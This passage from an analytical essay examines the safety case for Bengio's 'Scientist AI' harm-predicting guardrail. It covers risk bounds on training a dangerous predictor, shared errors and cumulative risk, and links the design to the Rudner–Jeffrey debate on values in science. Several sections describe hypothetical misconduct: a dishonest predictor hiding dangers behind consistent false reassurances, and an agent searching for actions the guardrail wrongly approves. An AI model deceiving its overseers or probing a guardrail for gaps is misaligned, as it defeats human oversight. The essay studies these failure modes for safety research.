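The 2026 design goes back to using the predictor's ordinary probability of harm, which is an average, and relies on a conservative threshold. Its safety argument is about whether training could produce a predictor that lets serious harm through. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer.

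They argue that a serious harm usually needs many wrong estimates that fit together. In their example, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is a severe decline in 100 healthy users. Causing that harm might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of possible predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

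They then argue that training has no reason to favour these rare predictors, because it never rewards the effects of an answer. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with about the same training error. Let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C\,R.$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but the usefulness of this bound depends almost entirely on whether $C$ and $R$ really are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Testers could disprove a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove the claim.

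The chatbot example shows that the argument is weakest when errors share a cause. The researchers call the 1 per cent figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independent errors. But a single flaw, such as treating gradual flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of predictors had that flaw, about 1 per cent would be dangerous. Neural networks reuse what they learn across many questions, so linked errors are likely. The researchers accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other evidence the predictor has to explain. That is plausible for crude errors, but subtle ones might conflict with little of that evidence.

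The paper also has a fallback argument that doesn't require $C$ to be small. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe. This argument doesn't cover predictors that are still some way from the limit, which include any that a company could build.

### Accuracy, safety and what the argument leaves out

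LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because "this action is harmless" is itself a prediction, and training that penalises bad predictions therefore also penalises false reassurance. This works only if training includes enough questions about harm, which the paper requires. Otherwise a predictor could be excellent on average but poor at the questions the guardrail relies on.

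The claim is reasonable with that condition. Safety can still conflict with usefulness, because a stricter threshold withholds more good answers. In the slot machine experiment, the safest settings earned the least.

LawZero says the argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover misuse by people, the safety of larger agents built on the predictor, or honest mistakes. For example, if the town's records contain no sign of the valve fault, even a perfect calculation from those records can miss it.

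The next step in the research is larger agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that researchers could build an agent by asking the predictor which action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. An outside critic objects in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* that the proposal neglects the consequences of success.

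Many small risks can also add up. Suppose the code releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1. If the increases add, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 per cent, even though no single answer comes near a threshold of 0.7. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, and say that designers must show separately that the whole series is safe.

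### Wrong about both at once

Asking one predictor two questions doesn't provide two independent checks. If the predictor has wrongly learned that the town replaced its old valves last year, it will give a high probability that the update will work and a low probability that it will cut off the water. Both answers come from the same mistake, so the second doesn't confirm the first, even though it seems to.

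If two independent checks each missed 5 per cent of faulty updates, only 0.25 per cent of faulty updates would get past both. If both checks relied on one predictor and always failed together, 5 per cent would get past both.

The researchers reply differently to honest and dishonest errors. If the evidence about the valves is thin, an honest predictor should be uncertain, which should raise its estimate of harm. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says people should not take an action if the AI is uncertain whether it is harmful. He accepts that the predictor might have information that its answers leave out, but argues that with enough data and computation its confident answers can be trusted.

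A dishonest predictor would have to hide a danger across many related questions. The design makes this harder by having the predictor break its reasoning into plain-language statements and give each one a probability. A false reassurance about the pumps would then need supporting statements about the valves, the records and the earlier repairs, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that this check could still miss knowledge the predictor cannot put into words.

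These replies address the worry about a hidden agenda well, but are weaker on the worry about ordinary shared error. A predictor that has learned something false about the valves may give it a high probability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a clever agent could search for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He answers that the system can also estimate how reliable each probability is and reject questions where it is unreliable. But that estimate comes from the same system, so it may be wrong on the same questions.

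A guardrail's rare errors are much more likely to matter when an agent searches through many actions. If the guardrail wrongly approved one in 10,000 harmful actions, and the agent tried 10,000 harmful actions with independent results, the chance of at least one getting through would be 63 per cent.

The 2024 rule could reduce shared error without a second predictor. The overseer could use the average to judge whether the update will work, and the worst plausible theory, here the valve fault, to judge whether it will cause harm. The two answers would then no longer depend on the same favourite theory. This fails if the valve fault isn't on the list, and then only someone with other information, such as the engineer who last serviced the pumps, is likely to catch the mistake.

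### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers argued in the 1950s about whether anyone can judge truth without considering the stakes. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that no amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work, because that work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses.

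Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children and a vet to pet monkeys, but the hypothesis doesn't specify the use. A single decision to accept or reject it cannot suit both. The scientist can instead give both the same probability. If that is 99 per cent, a vet who needs 95 per cent can use the batch, and a doctor who needs 99.99 per cent can refuse it.

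Scientist AI follows Jeffrey closely. The predictor supplies probabilities, and people define harm and set the thresholds in separate code. Two towns could use the same predictor even if one required a much lower risk than the other before updating its pumps.

The design departs from Jeffrey by sometimes withholding the probability. Jeffrey's scientist gives the doctor and the vet a probability, and any harm comes from what they do with it. In the pumping station example, giving the answer creates the risk. So someone has to consider the stakes before reporting the probability, even if the stakes did not influence it.

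Jeffrey would probably also have had doubts about the cautious rule. He called the minimax rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case, "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He still thought maximum caution was right in some situations, but said there was no account of which ones. The 2024 rule is less extreme because it ignores implausible theories, but it also leaves that question open. For example, it would apply the same caution to a possible day without water as to a possible day without a website.

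Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has to accept the hypothesis that it is 99 per cent, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

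Rudner's objection applies in practice to a predictor built with a limited budget. Someone has to decide when its estimates are good enough to use, and that depends on how much harm a bad estimate could do. Designers who use the cautious rule must also choose $\delta$, the chance that its guarantee fails. A five per cent chance might be acceptable for decisions about a slot machine but not for decisions about a town's water supply.

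The 2026 paper requires designers to devote a minimum share of training to questions about harm, because errors on those questions could allow a disaster. This doesn't change the right answer to any question. But computing power is limited, so extra training on these questions leaves less for others. A judgement about which mistakes matter most therefore helps determine where the predictor is accurate.
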